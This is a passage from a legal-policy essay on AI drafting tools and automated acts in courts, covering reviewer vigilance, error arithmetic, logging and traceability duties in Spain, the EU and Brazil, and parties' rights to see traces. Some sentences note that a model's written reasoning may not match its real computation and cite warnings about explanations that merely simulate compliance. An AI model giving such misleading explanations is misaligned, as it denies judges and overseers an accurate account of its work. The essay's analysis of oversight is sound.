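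A court could safely give judges this experience by seeding test drafts with known errors and recording how many each group of reviewers caught. If a group caught 40 out of 50, its estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The court should use closed cases, since a planted error in a live case could end up in a ruling. It should also keep individual results from the ministry, which could otherwise use them to pressure judges. None of the studies described above tried this method with judges, so its effect on their everyday vigilance is unknown. It would still measure how often reviewers notice errors, which cannot be read directly from a court's logs.

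Workload probably matters at least as much as training. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people were especially likely to skip independent checks when under cognitive load. The Los Angeles court sends its staff as many as 30,000 default judgment requests a year, which take 2,000 hours at four minutes each. The assistants who checked cases for the audit averaged 14.1 minutes per case, which would come to 7,050 hours. Even if AI reduced that time by the 25.9% seen in the experiment, thorough review would take more than 5,200 hours.

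Limiting the number of cases per reviewer would address this shortage directly. A minimum review time for each draft would be easier to enforce through software, but a judge could leave the draft open and do something else. Either measure would also reduce the speed gain for which the court bought the tool.

CEPEJ advises against making models as persuasive as possible. This advice is hard to apply literally, because a correct and well-reasoned draft will and should persuade people. Courts could apply it to features that make a draft more convincing but not more accurate, such as its tone or the layout of the approval screen.

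Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that explanations can increase over-reliance on automated advice, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A quotation with a page number is easy to check, but three paragraphs of fluent reasoning may not be. Worledge and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

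CEPEJ wants systems to identify the source of each statement and check legal citations automatically. This would help judges catch invented precedents and misquoted contracts. It would help less with omissions, because a source check covers only what the draft mentions.

### How many errors get through

The number of wrong rulings depends on both the tool and the people who review its drafts. If reviewers do not add mistakes of their own, the calculation is:

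wrong rulings = number of drafts × draft error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose a court produces 10,000 drafts a year. All the inputs below are illustrative.

| Draft error rate | Wrong drafts | Share that reviewers catch | Wrong rulings issued |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| 2% | 200 | 80% | 40 |
| 2% | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| 2% | 200 | 30% | 140 |

When the tool's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the number of wrong rulings falls from 100 to 40 if people remain equally careful. If they become less careful and catch only half the tool's errors, there are still 100 wrong rulings. If they catch fewer than half, the better tool leads to more wrong rulings than the worse one did.

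Reviewers will probably catch a somewhat smaller share of errors as a tool improves. A judge who reviews 20 drafts a day would see about one wrong draft a day at the 5% error rate, but only one every two and a half days at 2%, and may come to expect each draft to be correct. The remaining errors may also be harder to spot if developers have fixed the obvious ones. The size of the effect is uncertain because none of these studies followed the same reviewers while a tool improved. Agudo and colleagues suggest that one reason participants in an earlier bail experiment rarely changed their predictions was that they knew the program was right only 68% of the time. People who know that a tool is right 98% of the time might defer to it much more.

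Reviewers can also add errors. If they wrongly changed just 1% of the 9,500 correct drafts in the first row, they would create 95 more wrong rulings, almost doubling the total. This is a realistic concern, because assisted students in the Los Angeles study were right only 57% of the time when they rejected a case over the date of the last payment or the time limit for suing. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore make some results worse.

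The court also has to compare these figures with its record before it had the tool. If judges who wrote every ruling themselves would have made 150 errors, even the last row is a slight improvement. But in that row human review removes only 60 errors, compared with 400 in the first. The court would then depend mostly on the tool's accuracy, so it would need to test the tool and audit a sample of signed rulings.

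## What a traceable act must record

To find out whether a judge checked a signed draft, or whether a program counted the days correctly in an electronically sealed act, someone has to look at what the system recorded at the time, because the signature and the seal do not show this. Article 56.4(a) of the Spanish decree-law, as consolidated in the Boletín Oficial del Estado, requires court systems to ensure that people can identify every automated or proactive act as such, trace it and justify it.

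### Identifying, tracing and justifying an act

A court can meet its duty to make an automated act traceable but fail its duty to make the act identifiable as automated. Suppose a program sends a tenant a demand for unpaid rent and logs every step, but the document carries a clerk's printed name. A technician could trace the act, but the tenant cannot tell that it was automated and so has no reason to ask for the log.

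A second demand is clearly marked as issued by a program. The program took the tenant's address from a municipal register, and the system overwrote that address when the register changed. The tenant can tell that the act was automated, but nobody can trace which address the program used.

In a third case, a program declares a ruling final after 19 working days, although the law allows 20 for an appeal. The log lists each day the program counted, so the act is traceable, but the court cannot justify it.

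An act can also be justifiable without being traceable. If nobody appealed within 20 days, the case file alone justifies declaring the ruling final, even if the log is lost. But without the log, the court cannot tell whether the program checked for an appeal or was right by chance, and it needs to know that before relying on the program for further rulings.

The article does not define "justify". The Spanish *justificar* can mean giving reasons or proving something with documents, and a bare log might satisfy only the second meaning. Article 31, on activity logs, uses the related noun for the reason behind an operation, which supports the first meaning. Justifying an act should therefore mean stating the legal rule and the facts that met its conditions.

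The article also does not specify who must be able to identify the act, so a code in an internal database might satisfy its wording. Julià-Pijoan wants the court to tell the people affected that a computer system applied the law to them. This is the better reading, since an internal code would not help the tenant. For a proactive act, the label should also include the fact that the system started the act itself, and the trace should lead back to the file that supplied the information. If a death in the civil register triggered a notice, the record must include the register entry and the time the system read it.

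### Transparency, explainability and reviewability

Julià-Pijoan defines a system as traceable if its design lets someone reconstruct the sequence of operations that led to a particular result. He calls this a technical precondition of the right of defence, because people cannot rebut a decision without knowing how the system reached it. Transparency, by contrast, means giving the public the information they need to understand how the system works. If a ministry publishes the code of its deadline calculator but keeps no record of individual calculations, the system is transparent, but nobody can trace how it produced a particular deadline.

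Explainability has two meanings in these sources. For Julià-Pijoan, it means that the people affected can understand the information, so the court should use plain language and perhaps examples. CEPEJ, borrowing from an international technical report, defines it as the level of understanding of how a system came up with a given result. A court that wrote a clear leaflet about a model whose individual answers nobody can explain would satisfy only the first meaning.

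*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) uses "reviewability" to mean keeping and providing technical and organisational records that let someone assess a system, its context and its outputs. The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts mostly examine how an official reached a decision rather than its merits. For example, they ask whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. A reviewer can often answer that question about an automated decision without understanding the model, by checking who chose the data, what someone entered in the case and what the system displayed to the user.

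Cobbe and colleagues want the information to be relevant to the person asking for an account, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. A debtor's lawyer who asks why a deadline expired needs the date of service and the days the program counted. A 400-page server log may contain both and still be useless to the lawyer. Julià-Pijoan draws on their work and warns of an "illusion of control", in which a mass of technical material enters the case and makes the defence harder.

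Cobbe and colleagues propose records that start with the purchase and design of the system, before any individual decision, and continue through later audits. They call it "unwitting opacity" when staff do not record organisational facts because they do not realise anyone will need them. For example, a court might log every output of a tool that reads invoices but not record that the supplier never tested it on handwritten ones.

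Their model needs one adjustment for courts. English administrative law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so reviewing a decision there can consist mostly of reviewing the process behind it. Spanish judgments, however, must state their reasons, and a good record of how a judge produced a ruling cannot make up for missing reasons.

### The record of a rule-based act

Suppose a program declares a ruling final. The losing party had 20 working days to appeal, and Spanish civil procedure accepts a filing until 15:00 on the next working day. The record of this invented case might look like this:

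| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Act | Declaration that the ruling in case 412/2026 is final; automated |
| Input data and source | Service took effect on 1 September 2026 (delivery system); no appeal found (appeals register, search at 15:05 on 30 September) |
| Rule version | Appeal deadline rule 3.2; holiday calendar 2026-04 |
| Conditions tested | 20 working days ended on 29 September: yes. Extra filing time ended at 15:00 on 30 September: yes. Appeal on register: no |
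| Result | Ruling declared final |
| Time | 30 September 2026, 15:06 |
| Seal | Electronic seal of the issuing court |
| Later changes | 2 October, 09:40: clerk suspends the declaration; reason: calendar 2026-04 omits the local holiday on 14 September |

With the holiday included, the 20 days ended on 30 September and the party could file until 15:00 on 1 October. It filed at 11:20 that morning, so the appeal was in time, although the system had already declared the ruling final.

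The calendar version is the most useful entry here. Without it, staff who repeated the calculation in November with a corrected calendar would get the right date and might conclude that the program had never been wrong. The version number also lets them search for every other ruling that the same calendar affected. The source of each input matters too, because correcting the calendar would not fix the error if the delivery system had supplied the wrong date of service.

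The program should record each condition it checks separately. Julià-Pijoan expects automation to merge steps that are now distinct, so that a creditor's filing, the court's admission of the claim and the demand for payment become almost one operation. Courts would no longer need a document for each step, and he relies on traceability to keep every step open to challenge. That works only if the log is detailed enough. An entry that reads "demand issued" does not show whether the program checked that the debt was due.

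The seal and its alternative, a verification code, help to show that a document is authentic, but an authentic document can still contain the wrong date. Article 25 makes both optional. A seal certificate must contain the information needed to determine the organisational or territorial scope of the act, or its nature. A verification code lets the recipient compare the document with the version on the court's website.

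Sealing the document also does not protect the log, which an administrator could alter afterwards. One safeguard is to store a digital fingerprint of each entry with another institution. The fingerprint is a short string calculated from the entry, and changing a single character of the entry would produce a different string. Staff should also add corrections as new entries, leaving the originals in place. If the clerk in the example had overwritten the original calculation, the court would appear to have applied the right deadline from the start.

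The entry for rule 3.2 should refer to a separate file on the system, showing who approved the rule, which legal provision it applies and how staff tested it. A manual cannot replace the entry or the file. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice often differs from written procedure. For example, a manual may require a clerk to check every flagged address, while the log records 300 approvals in two minutes.

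### The record of a generated draft

The record of a draft must cover a person's work as well as the software's. In another invented case, a lender claims €9,000 plus interest, and the debtor has disputed the interest rate in a letter.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Court drafting tool 2.4; language model version of 12 May 2026; settings stored |
| Request | Judge A, 9 November 2026, 10:02 |
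| Instructions | Standing instructions, version 7; judge's request: draft a judgment for the lender, with interest at the contract rate |
| Documents supplied | Claim, contract and defence; two precedents that the tool retrieved |
| Output | Full draft stored at 10:03; it states that nobody disputes the interest rate |
| Judge's edits | Judge opens the debtor's letter at 10:21, deletes the statement and rewrites three paragraphs on interest |
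| Validation | Judge A signs the final text at 11:05 |

Staff can see from this log that the mistake probably happened because nobody gave the model the letter. The court could change the tool to list the documents in the file that the model has not received. If the log had not recorded which documents the model received, staff might have blamed the model and bought a better one, which would have missed the same letter.

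The record needs to include the model's standing instructions because they apply to every draft and the judge may never see them. For example, an instruction to treat a fact as undisputed unless the formal defence contests it would let its author settle a point of procedure without any judge noticing.

The times are useful evidence, but they prove little by themselves. A judge who signed at 10:04 would probably not have read the draft. But opening the letter at 10:21 does not prove that the judge read it, and a judge who had studied a printed copy the day before might never open it on screen.

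To show the edits, the court needs to keep only the original draft and the signed text. Anyone comparing them can see that the judge corrected the passage on interest. Recording every keystroke would also capture sentences the judge tried and abandoned, which reveal far more about the judge than about the tool.

### Why a log does not explain a model's answer

Suppose instead that the model had received the letter and still wrote that nobody disputed the rate. The log would show the letter as input and the false sentence as output, but not how the model got from one to the other.

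Each step in the deadline program corresponds to a legal condition, so the list of steps also explains the result. A language model's steps are arithmetic operations. A typical model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) performs roughly 140 billion operations for each piece of text it generates, or about 350 trillion for a draft of 2,500 pieces. Even if a court stored every operation, no lawyer could find the point at which the letter stopped affecting the draft. Researchers can connect some patterns inside a model to its outputs, but they cannot yet turn the calculation behind a whole draft into a reliable list of reasons.

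Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a court can log that text. It may contain a clue, such as a sign that the model confused two letters. But the model generates this text in the same way as the draft, and the text may not match the calculation that produced the answer. CEPEJ warns of "superficial compliance simulations" that hide a system's real logic.

Repeating the request may not reproduce the same draft, because language models usually pick each word or part of a word partly at random. If a model gives "disputed" a probability of 55% and "undisputed" 45%, two runs can easily differ at that word, and the rest of each draft builds on the word chosen.

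Staff can often switch off the random choice so that the model always picks the most likely next word, but its output may still differ slightly between runs. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the last digit. In standard computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A server may change the order of its sums depending on how many requests it is handling, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The supplier may also have updated the model without changing the product's name, or the case-law database may have grown.

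A court therefore has to store the draft, because it cannot count on generating it again. Repeated tests can still show how often to expect the mistake, though they would not explain the original draft. Suppose staff run the request 100 times with the letter and 100 times without it, and the false statement appears in 8 drafts with the letter and 95 without. The letter clearly affects the result, but the tool sometimes makes the false statement even with it. The tests need the same model version, so the court's contract should require the supplier to keep old versions available.

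These limits make one of CEPEJ's recommendations difficult to apply. Paragraph 51 of its guidelines calls for "full traceability of AI reasoning processes" as a safeguard for a fair trial. A footnote cites ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and describes this traceability as keeping detailed logs of data inputs, model decisions, errors and user interactions. A court can keep such logs, and the record of Judge A's draft already contains most of this information.

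Under paragraph 74, which is much more demanding, systems should disclose their internal inference process, and courts should use only interpretable models, whose decision process can be inspected. Taken literally, this would exclude today's large language models, although the same guidelines suggest using them to summarise files and draft routine orders. A supplier that cannot meet this standard also has an incentive to provide explanations that merely look convincing, which is the danger the paragraph describes. That weakens the case for keeping the standard as a goal to put pressure on suppliers. Until interpretability improves, courts would do better to insist on the logs described in the footnote and test the tools repeatedly.

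### Legal duties to keep records

Article 58.2 of the Spanish decree-law covers automated, proactive and assisted acts. It requires the decision criteria to be public and objective, and a record to be kept of "the decisions taken at each moment". For a rule-based program, the court can publish the conditions that the program tests. A language model has no such list, and the nearest equivalents are its standing instructions, the sources it searches and the tests it had to pass before the court adopted it.

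"Decisions" could mean the system's results or the choices people make when they change the criteria. The record should include both, because a result from September has to be judged by the criteria in force at the time, even if the court rewrote them in October.

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists the data each entry must contain only for certain biometric systems. A supplier could plausibly comply without storing everything that the record of Judge A's draft contains.

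Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the courts or authorities that run the systems. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, may set a different period. Six months is short for litigation. A debtor may learn of a case only when the court seizes part of their wages eight months after the payment order, and by then the log may be gone. Since the period has to suit the system's purpose, a court has a good argument for keeping the log for as long as someone can challenge the automated act. These duties, like the AI Act's other duties for high-risk systems, do not yet bind courts.

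In Brazil, Resolution 615 of the Conselho Nacional de Justiça already requires a record of the automated sources and the degree of human supervision behind a high-risk system's results before a court puts the system into use. The court must also log the system's operation automatically, where technically possible, so that it can check accuracy, look for discriminatory results and detect misuse.

Tools that help judges write rulings are normally low-risk in Brazil, so these duties do not cover them, but a lighter set does. Electronic case systems must display the AI models in use, with their versions, and label AI-generated products in their logs. When a judge uses generative AI to help write a ruling, mentioning it in the text is optional, but the court's internal system must record it automatically. In March, the Conselho Nacional de Justiça (2026) amended the article on its national AI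 committee but did not change these rules.

The Brazilian record may therefore show that a judge used AI, but not what the judge asked. The resolution requires the systems that courts buy to offer the option of not storing prompts or of deleting them. A court's internal system also cannot automatically record what a judge does in a chatbot under a private subscription. Judges with such subscriptions must inform their court about their use, so the record of that use depends on what they report.

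The resolution also recommends ISO/IEC 42001 as a reference for good practice "as far as possible". According to CEPEJ, the standard identifies broad categories of information to log. A court would still have to decide which details a draft's record needs, such as the version of the standing instructions.

### The gap for assisted drafts in Spain

The duty to make acts identifiable, traceable and justifiable applies only to the automated, proactive acts in article 56. Article 57, on assisted drafts, contains no equivalent. The drafters may have thought that the judge's signature and reasons made one unnecessary, but as a result the express duty of traceability covers a program that numbers the pages of a file and not a tool that writes a full judgment.

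Other provisions fill part of the gap. Article 58.2 requires some record of decisions for all three kinds of act. Article 31 requires court systems to log operations such as collecting, consulting, altering, combining and deleting data, with the reason, date and time. The log must also identify anyone who consults or discloses personal data. These duties apply to everyone who interacts with the system, including maintenance staff. When a tool reads a debtor's contract to prepare a draft, the system should therefore log that operation under article 31.

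But article 31 is mainly a data-protection rule. Its log could show that Judge A's tool consulted the contract at 10:02 without recording the instructions, the model version or the text the tool produced. That log would help a debtor whose data had leaked more than one whose judgment contained a false statement.

For judges, section ten of Instruction 2/2026 adds that AI systems must guarantee the "traceability of the operations carried out". The Consejo General del Poder Judicial placed this duty in a section on personal data, next to rules on security and unauthorised access. "Operations" could include generating and editing a draft, but a ministry could argue that it means only operations on data. The instruction does not specify what to record or for how long, and it does not apply to drafts for clerks or prosecutors.

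The simplest solution would be to extend article 56.4(a) to assisted acts. The committee that coordinates electronic justice could also act without waiting for a new law, because article 58.1 allows it to define the specifications for all three kinds of system. It could require every drafting tool to store the same items as the record of Judge A's draft. But the article only says that the committee "may" do this, so there is no guarantee that it will.

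### Secrecy of deliberation and surveillance

A full log of a draft would also record part of a judge's thinking, because a judge may ask a tool for the best argument against a provisional view, or for a draft in favour of each side. Spanish law keeps courts' deliberations secret, and a losing party who saw those requests could present them as evidence of bias or doubt. Nobody records a judge's conversations with a human assistant, so it may seem odd to record similar ones with software.

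The comparison with a human assistant has limits, because an assistant can answer questions later about what happened, while an auditor may need the prompts to find a fault in a shared tool. But judges who expect others to read their prompts may stop exploring weak points in their reasoning, or turn to a private chatbot that the court cannot log.

The logs also create a separate risk of surveillance. In much of Spain, the justice ministry runs the servers. If it could read the logs, it might learn how a judge was leaning in a case against the state before the ruling, or rank judges by how quickly they signed drafts. Cobbe and colleagues recognise that records made for accountability can expose people to surveillance and breaches of privacy. They recommend encryption, access controls and a log of who opened the records and why.

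Article 31 already requires anyone entering the system for a purpose outside ordinary court work, including maintenance and inspection, to get prior authorisation from the competent clerk or, where appropriate, the head of the service. Inspection bodies of the judicial council, the prosecution service and the ministry must notify the administration that provides the service. But where the ministry itself provides the service, its inspection body would be notifying another part of the same ministry.

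A court could divide the record into an open layer and a sealed layer. The open layer would contain the model version, the times, the list of documents supplied and the fact that a judge validated the text. The sealed layer would contain the prompts and the original draft, both encrypted. The ministry could store the encrypted file while a judicial body kept the key, so that neither could read it alone. A higher court could order the sealed layer opened for a specific reason, such as evidence that the judge had signed a draft unread, and the system would record each opening. A digital fingerprint in the open layer would show whether anyone had altered the sealed layer.

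Some material may not need storing, even under seal. If a judge asks a tool to explain an area of law and uses none of its text, the record could show only that the judge used the tool. But a judge could also label a request for a whole draft as research and paste the result into the ruling. A workable rule would therefore depend on how the judge uses the output, with the system keeping the full record whenever generated text enters the ruling.

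In Spain, the judicial council is the obvious body to hold the key, because it is independent of the ministry and already audits AI systems for judges. But it can also discipline judges, who might fear its access more than the ministry's. A unit with no part in discipline or promotion should therefore hold the key, and the council should not be able to search the sealed logs for misconduct without a specific complaint.

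## What traceability gives the parties

A log that only technicians can open may help a court repair its software, but it doesn't help a debtor whose deadline the software miscounted. Spanish law requires automated acts to be traceable but doesn't specify who may see the trace, so parties who want access have to argue for it.

### Why a party needs the trace

The argument for access starts from people's right to contest official acts that affect them. To contest an automated act, they need to know that a program produced it and how the program reached the result, so they need the trace.

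Spanish and European law support the first step. The preamble to the decree-law, published in Spain's official gazette, BOE (2023), invokes the right to effective judicial protection in article 24 of the constitution, which also forbids leaving anyone without a defence. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing, and the Council of Europe points to case law under which people must have a clear, practical opportunity to challenge an act that interferes with their rights. In *Farcaş and Others v. Romania* (2018), a court served documents only by publishing them in an insolvency bulletin. The applicants could not afford the paper version and had no internet access to read the online one. The European Court of Human Rights found that their right of access to a court had become illusory.

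Parties need the trace to prove only some errors. A party can use a calendar to show that a program counted 19 working days instead of 20, without knowing how the program works. But a debtor who never received a demand may find only a note in the file that the court sent it. The debtor needs the trace to show that the program took the address from an outdated register. Knowing that a program was responsible also gives a lawyer reason to look for other people with the same problem.

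A party needs the trace when the act itself does not reveal the error. Since nobody can tell in advance which errors those will be, a court should provide a basic trace without first asking the party to prove an error.

Equality of arms, which is part of a fair trial, also supports the argument. It requires that each side have a reasonable chance to present its case without being at a disadvantage against the other. The Council of Europe takes this to suggest that a party should always know an AI system's role in the proceedings, the criteria it uses and its possible effect on the outcome. A company that files 5,000 debt claims a year can learn by trial and error what a court's program accepts, whereas a debtor sees the program's work once. The imbalance is greater if the state is a party and its own ministry runs the software.

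But equality of arms compares the two sides with each other, so if neither knows how the program works, neither has an advantage. The right to adversarial proceedings may then be more useful, because it allows parties to comment on material submitted to influence the court. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judiciary* (Terzidou, 2022) also finds that AI in courts can put this right at risk. An AI summary of the evidence can influence a judge as much as a lawyer's filing can. Still, no party submitted it, and parties have never had a general right to read the notes that a judge's assistant prepares. Extending the right to a court's own tools would therefore need more justification than applying it to an AI analysis that the prosecution relies on.

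### Whether the reasons are enough

Automated acts often come without reasons that a party can attack, and the trace is then the closest thing to a statement of reasons. For example, a declaration that a ruling is final may consist of two lines and a seal. The losing party learns the result but not which date of service the program used or when it searched for an appeal.

The objection is much stronger for signed rulings. If a judgment wrongly states that nobody disputed the interest rate, the debtor can point to the letter in the file that disputed it. An appeal court can correct the mistake without knowing whether it came from a judge, an assistant or a language model.

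However, the parties cannot always detect a machine's error from the judge's reasons. Suppose a judge relies on a machine translation of a witness statement that turned "I may have signed it" into "I signed it". The judge's reasons may be careful and consistent, and both parties' lawyers may have read only the translation. Unless the lawyers know that a machine produced it, they have little reason to ask an interpreter to check it. A party also cannot tell from the reasons whether the judge examined a generated draft before signing it.

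Courts could give parties the trace of every automated act, and tell them when a machine has translated or summarised evidence. A judge's prompts and original draft should stay sealed unless a party can show a specific sign of a problem.

### Challenging the tool as well as the result

An appeal normally concerns the facts of a case and the law that applies to them. Julià-Pijoan argues that when a program produces the act, a party should also be able to challenge the program's design, its settings and the technical conditions in which the court runs it. These invented examples show how the evidence would differ:

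| Type of defect | Example | Evidence the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The program accepts any attached file as proof of a debt | The conditions in the program and the legal rule behind them |
| Settings | The holiday calendar omits a local holiday | The calendar version in use on the day |
| Malfunction | The program searches for appeals before that morning's filings have loaded | The times of the search and the filing |
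| Discrimination | An identity check often fails for people with one surname, many of them foreigners | Results from a large number of cases |

The trace of a single case would be enough to reveal the settings error and the malfunction, but not the discrimination. Julià-Pijoan proposes that the authorities publish regular reports on the quality and security of each tool. In Brazil, Resolution 615 of the Conselho Nacional de Justiça lets the bar association, prosecutors and other bodies with standing see the impact assessments of an AI system if there are signs that it has violated fundamental rights. They can also ask the national AI committee to consider an audit. A bar association can collect complaints from hundreds of lawyers, which an individual litigant could not do.

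Julià-Pijoan includes inadequate quality or security standards among the possible grounds. This could go too far if the defect had no bearing on the case. Suppose a ministry is a year late with its security report, but the program has correctly demanded payment of an undisputed debt. Allowing the debtor to defeat the demand because the report was late would punish the creditor for the ministry's delay. A party should have to show that the defect could have affected the act. The burden could then shift to the authorities to show that it had no effect, since they hold the records.

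A party has a stronger ground for challenging a decision when the program departs from the law. Julià-Pijoan cites the view in administrative law that a decision should be annulled if the algorithm behind it contradicts the rules the legislature adopted. The design defect in the table is of this kind, because the law requires the debt to be documented and the program requires only that something be attached.

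Few parties could argue such a point today. According to Julià-Pijoan, lawyers lack the documentation they would need for all the automation tools the justice ministry is developing. He proposes a public website with the documents for each tool, including user manuals. This would help most in small cases, because someone who owes €600 will not pay an expert €2,000 to find out how a program works.

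### Who may see the trace in Spain

Article 56.4(a) of the decree-law, which contains the duty of traceability, does not specify who should receive the trace. The neighbouring provisions, in the consolidated text in BOE (2023), do not specify this either. Article 58.2 makes the decision criteria public, so anyone should be able to read the rule for counting a deadline, but not necessarily the record of a particular calculation. Article 58.1 lets the committee that coordinates electronic justice audit the system and its source code, but gives the parties no role in the audit.

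Spanish administrative law requires an administration to indicate which body is responsible for challenges to an automated act, as a September 2023 notice in the same gazette explains (BOE, 2023). Article 56 has no such requirement. A tenant who receives an automated court order can work out from the seal which court issued it, but may still not know where to ask for the log.

The better argument is for giving the parties access to the trace, because traceability would add little to the right of defence if only the authorities could use it. A ministry could argue that the drafters deliberately said nothing about access, since they made the criteria public and could have done the same with the trace. A court can respect both points by showing the trace to the parties but not to the general public.

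The simplest way to give the parties access to the trace is to put it in the electronic case file, which they can normally consult. *La actuación administrativa algorítmica* (Tahirí Moreno, 2025) proposes something similar for public administration, treating algorithmic decisions as administrative acts that must form part of the file so that they can be reviewed. The case file could include the whole trace of an automated court act, but only the unsealed part of the record for a draft ruling.

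Until the law is clearer, a party should formally request the trace. In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), the prosecution had used an electronic system to process a large collection of data, and the defendants complained that they could not see all of it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that denying access to at least one set of data raised an issue under article 6. It found no violation, partly because the prosecution did not know the contents of the full collection either, and partly because the defendants had never formally asked a court for access. A lawyer who only telephones the court office about a log could likewise be found not to have made a formal request.

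### Three judgments on access

The most important Spanish judgment on access concerns a program called BOSCO. *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025* explains that an energy ministry uses it to check whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills as "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumers. Configuration errors affected thousands of vulnerable people. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for the source code, but the ministry refused.

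In 2021 the first court to hear the case sided with the ministry. It reasoned that an administrative body makes the decision, that the program is only a tool, and that anyone who disagrees can challenge the decision itself. This is the same objection as before, that a party doesn't need traceability because it already has the reasons. But an applicant who challenges one refusal cannot easily discover whether the program misapplies the rules to everyone in the same position.

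Spain's Supreme Court reversed that outcome on 11 September 2025. Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) weighed the interests for and against disclosure and ordered the ministry to provide the code. The ministry had cited intellectual property and security, but the court found that neither justified a refusal. According to the judgment's summary, the court also held that access to public information is a constitutional right that people can enforce against the authorities, not just a principle to guide them.

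BOSCO belongs to an administration, and Civio relied on the transparency law, not on the rights of a party to a case. The judgment could still help people obtain the code of court software. A ministry that owns the program that issues payment demands is subject to the same law as the energy ministry and would have to justify withholding the code. Security might be a stronger reason to withhold it if criminals could use the code to interfere with cases.

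An expert could learn from the source code that the program refuses claims without an attachment, but would need a trace to learn which attachment it found in a particular case. The code is even less informative when a court uses a language model, whose behaviour comes mostly from its training.

In judgment 8472 of 13 December 2019, Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled on a challenge by teachers whom the education ministry had assigned to posts around the country using an algorithm. The court held that people must be able to know that an authority is using an algorithm and to understand its logic, including who created it, how it reaches decisions, which factors it prioritises and which data it uses. The supplier could not rely on business secrecy, because a company that provides tools for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it.

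The judgment concerned an administrative body and does not bind courts outside Italy, but its argument about suppliers applies at least as well to judicial power. A company that sells a court a program for issuing eviction orders knows that tenants will want to contest them. The Council of State also held that an algorithm should not be the only basis for a decision. This holding is harder to reconcile with Spain's automated acts, where no person takes part in the individual case.

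In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a private company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment, citing the GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claimed that some information was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the data-protection authority or the court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

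This kind of explanation would suit an automated court act well. A court could tell a party that the program would not have declared the ruling final if service had taken effect one day later, so the party would know which date to check. But companies could not use this right, and it would cover a signed ruling only if the draft behind it counted as an automated decision. Under Spain's law on the judiciary, requests for access to personal data in a case must also follow the ordinary rules of procedure. The procedure for trade secrets poses another problem, because a court that uses the tool would be deciding how much to reveal about its own work, a decision that a higher court should make.

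Of the three rulings, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* comes closest to what a party needs, because it concerns how a system used one person's data. The other two are more useful to an organisation checking whether a program works lawfully in general.

### Explanations under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions that affect them. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes tools that help judges with facts and law. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

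If an AI tool drafted the judgment in a debtor's case, a good explanation might be that the tool wrote the whole text from the claim, the contract and the defence, and that the judge then rewrote the section on interest. The debtor could not learn this from the reasons in the judgment.

National or EU law can make exceptions to this right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It also depends on the high-risk classification, so parties probably cannot use it against a court until December 2027, when the high-risk duties reach the administration of justice. Tahirí Moreno regards article 86 as an expression of the duty to give reasons, but expects it to have very little effect on public administration for now. He also points out that many of the algorithmic systems that administrations use fall outside the Act.

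Oddly, a party to court proceedings could then ask for an explanation of a signed ruling, which already contains reasons, but not of an unexplained demand from a program with fixed rules, because the program is not AI under the Act. Tahirí Moreno would avoid this gap by basing safeguards on a system's effect on people, whatever technique it uses. That seems the better approach for automated court acts.

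### Telling the parties that a court used AI

People cannot ask for an explanation of a tool they do not know about. Under article 26(11) of the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems to make or assist decisions about individuals must inform those individuals. Courts do not have to comply with this duty yet either, and it is not owed to companies.

Brazilian courts must tell the people who use their services, in simple language, when those services involve AI. They must stress that the AI's proposal is advisory and that a competent authority will make the final decision. They can do this through notices in their systems or through leaflets and guides. But judges may choose whether to mention AI in the text of a ruling. A litigant might therefore know that the court uses AI without finding out whether it helped to write the judgment against her. Few Brazilian judges systematically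 disclose their use of AI.

Paraguay has gone further with its Supreme Court's Resolution 12.677, which Universidad de los Andes' *Operational Policy establishing guidelines for the use of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026) lists as mandatory and in force. According to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support and human oversight*, courts must disclose AI tools that influence judicial processes. CADE Project's *Paraguay adopts AI rules for courts, emphasising human oversight and transparency* describes the duty slightly more broadly, as an expectation that courts will disclose AI use in proceedings, especially where it influences outcomes or recommendations.

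"Influence" is a difficult test to apply. A judge who asks a chatbot for counterarguments and rejects them all may believe it had no influence, even though the exercise made the judge more confident. A test based on what the tool did, such as drafting part of the ruling or summarising evidence, would be easier to follow and check.

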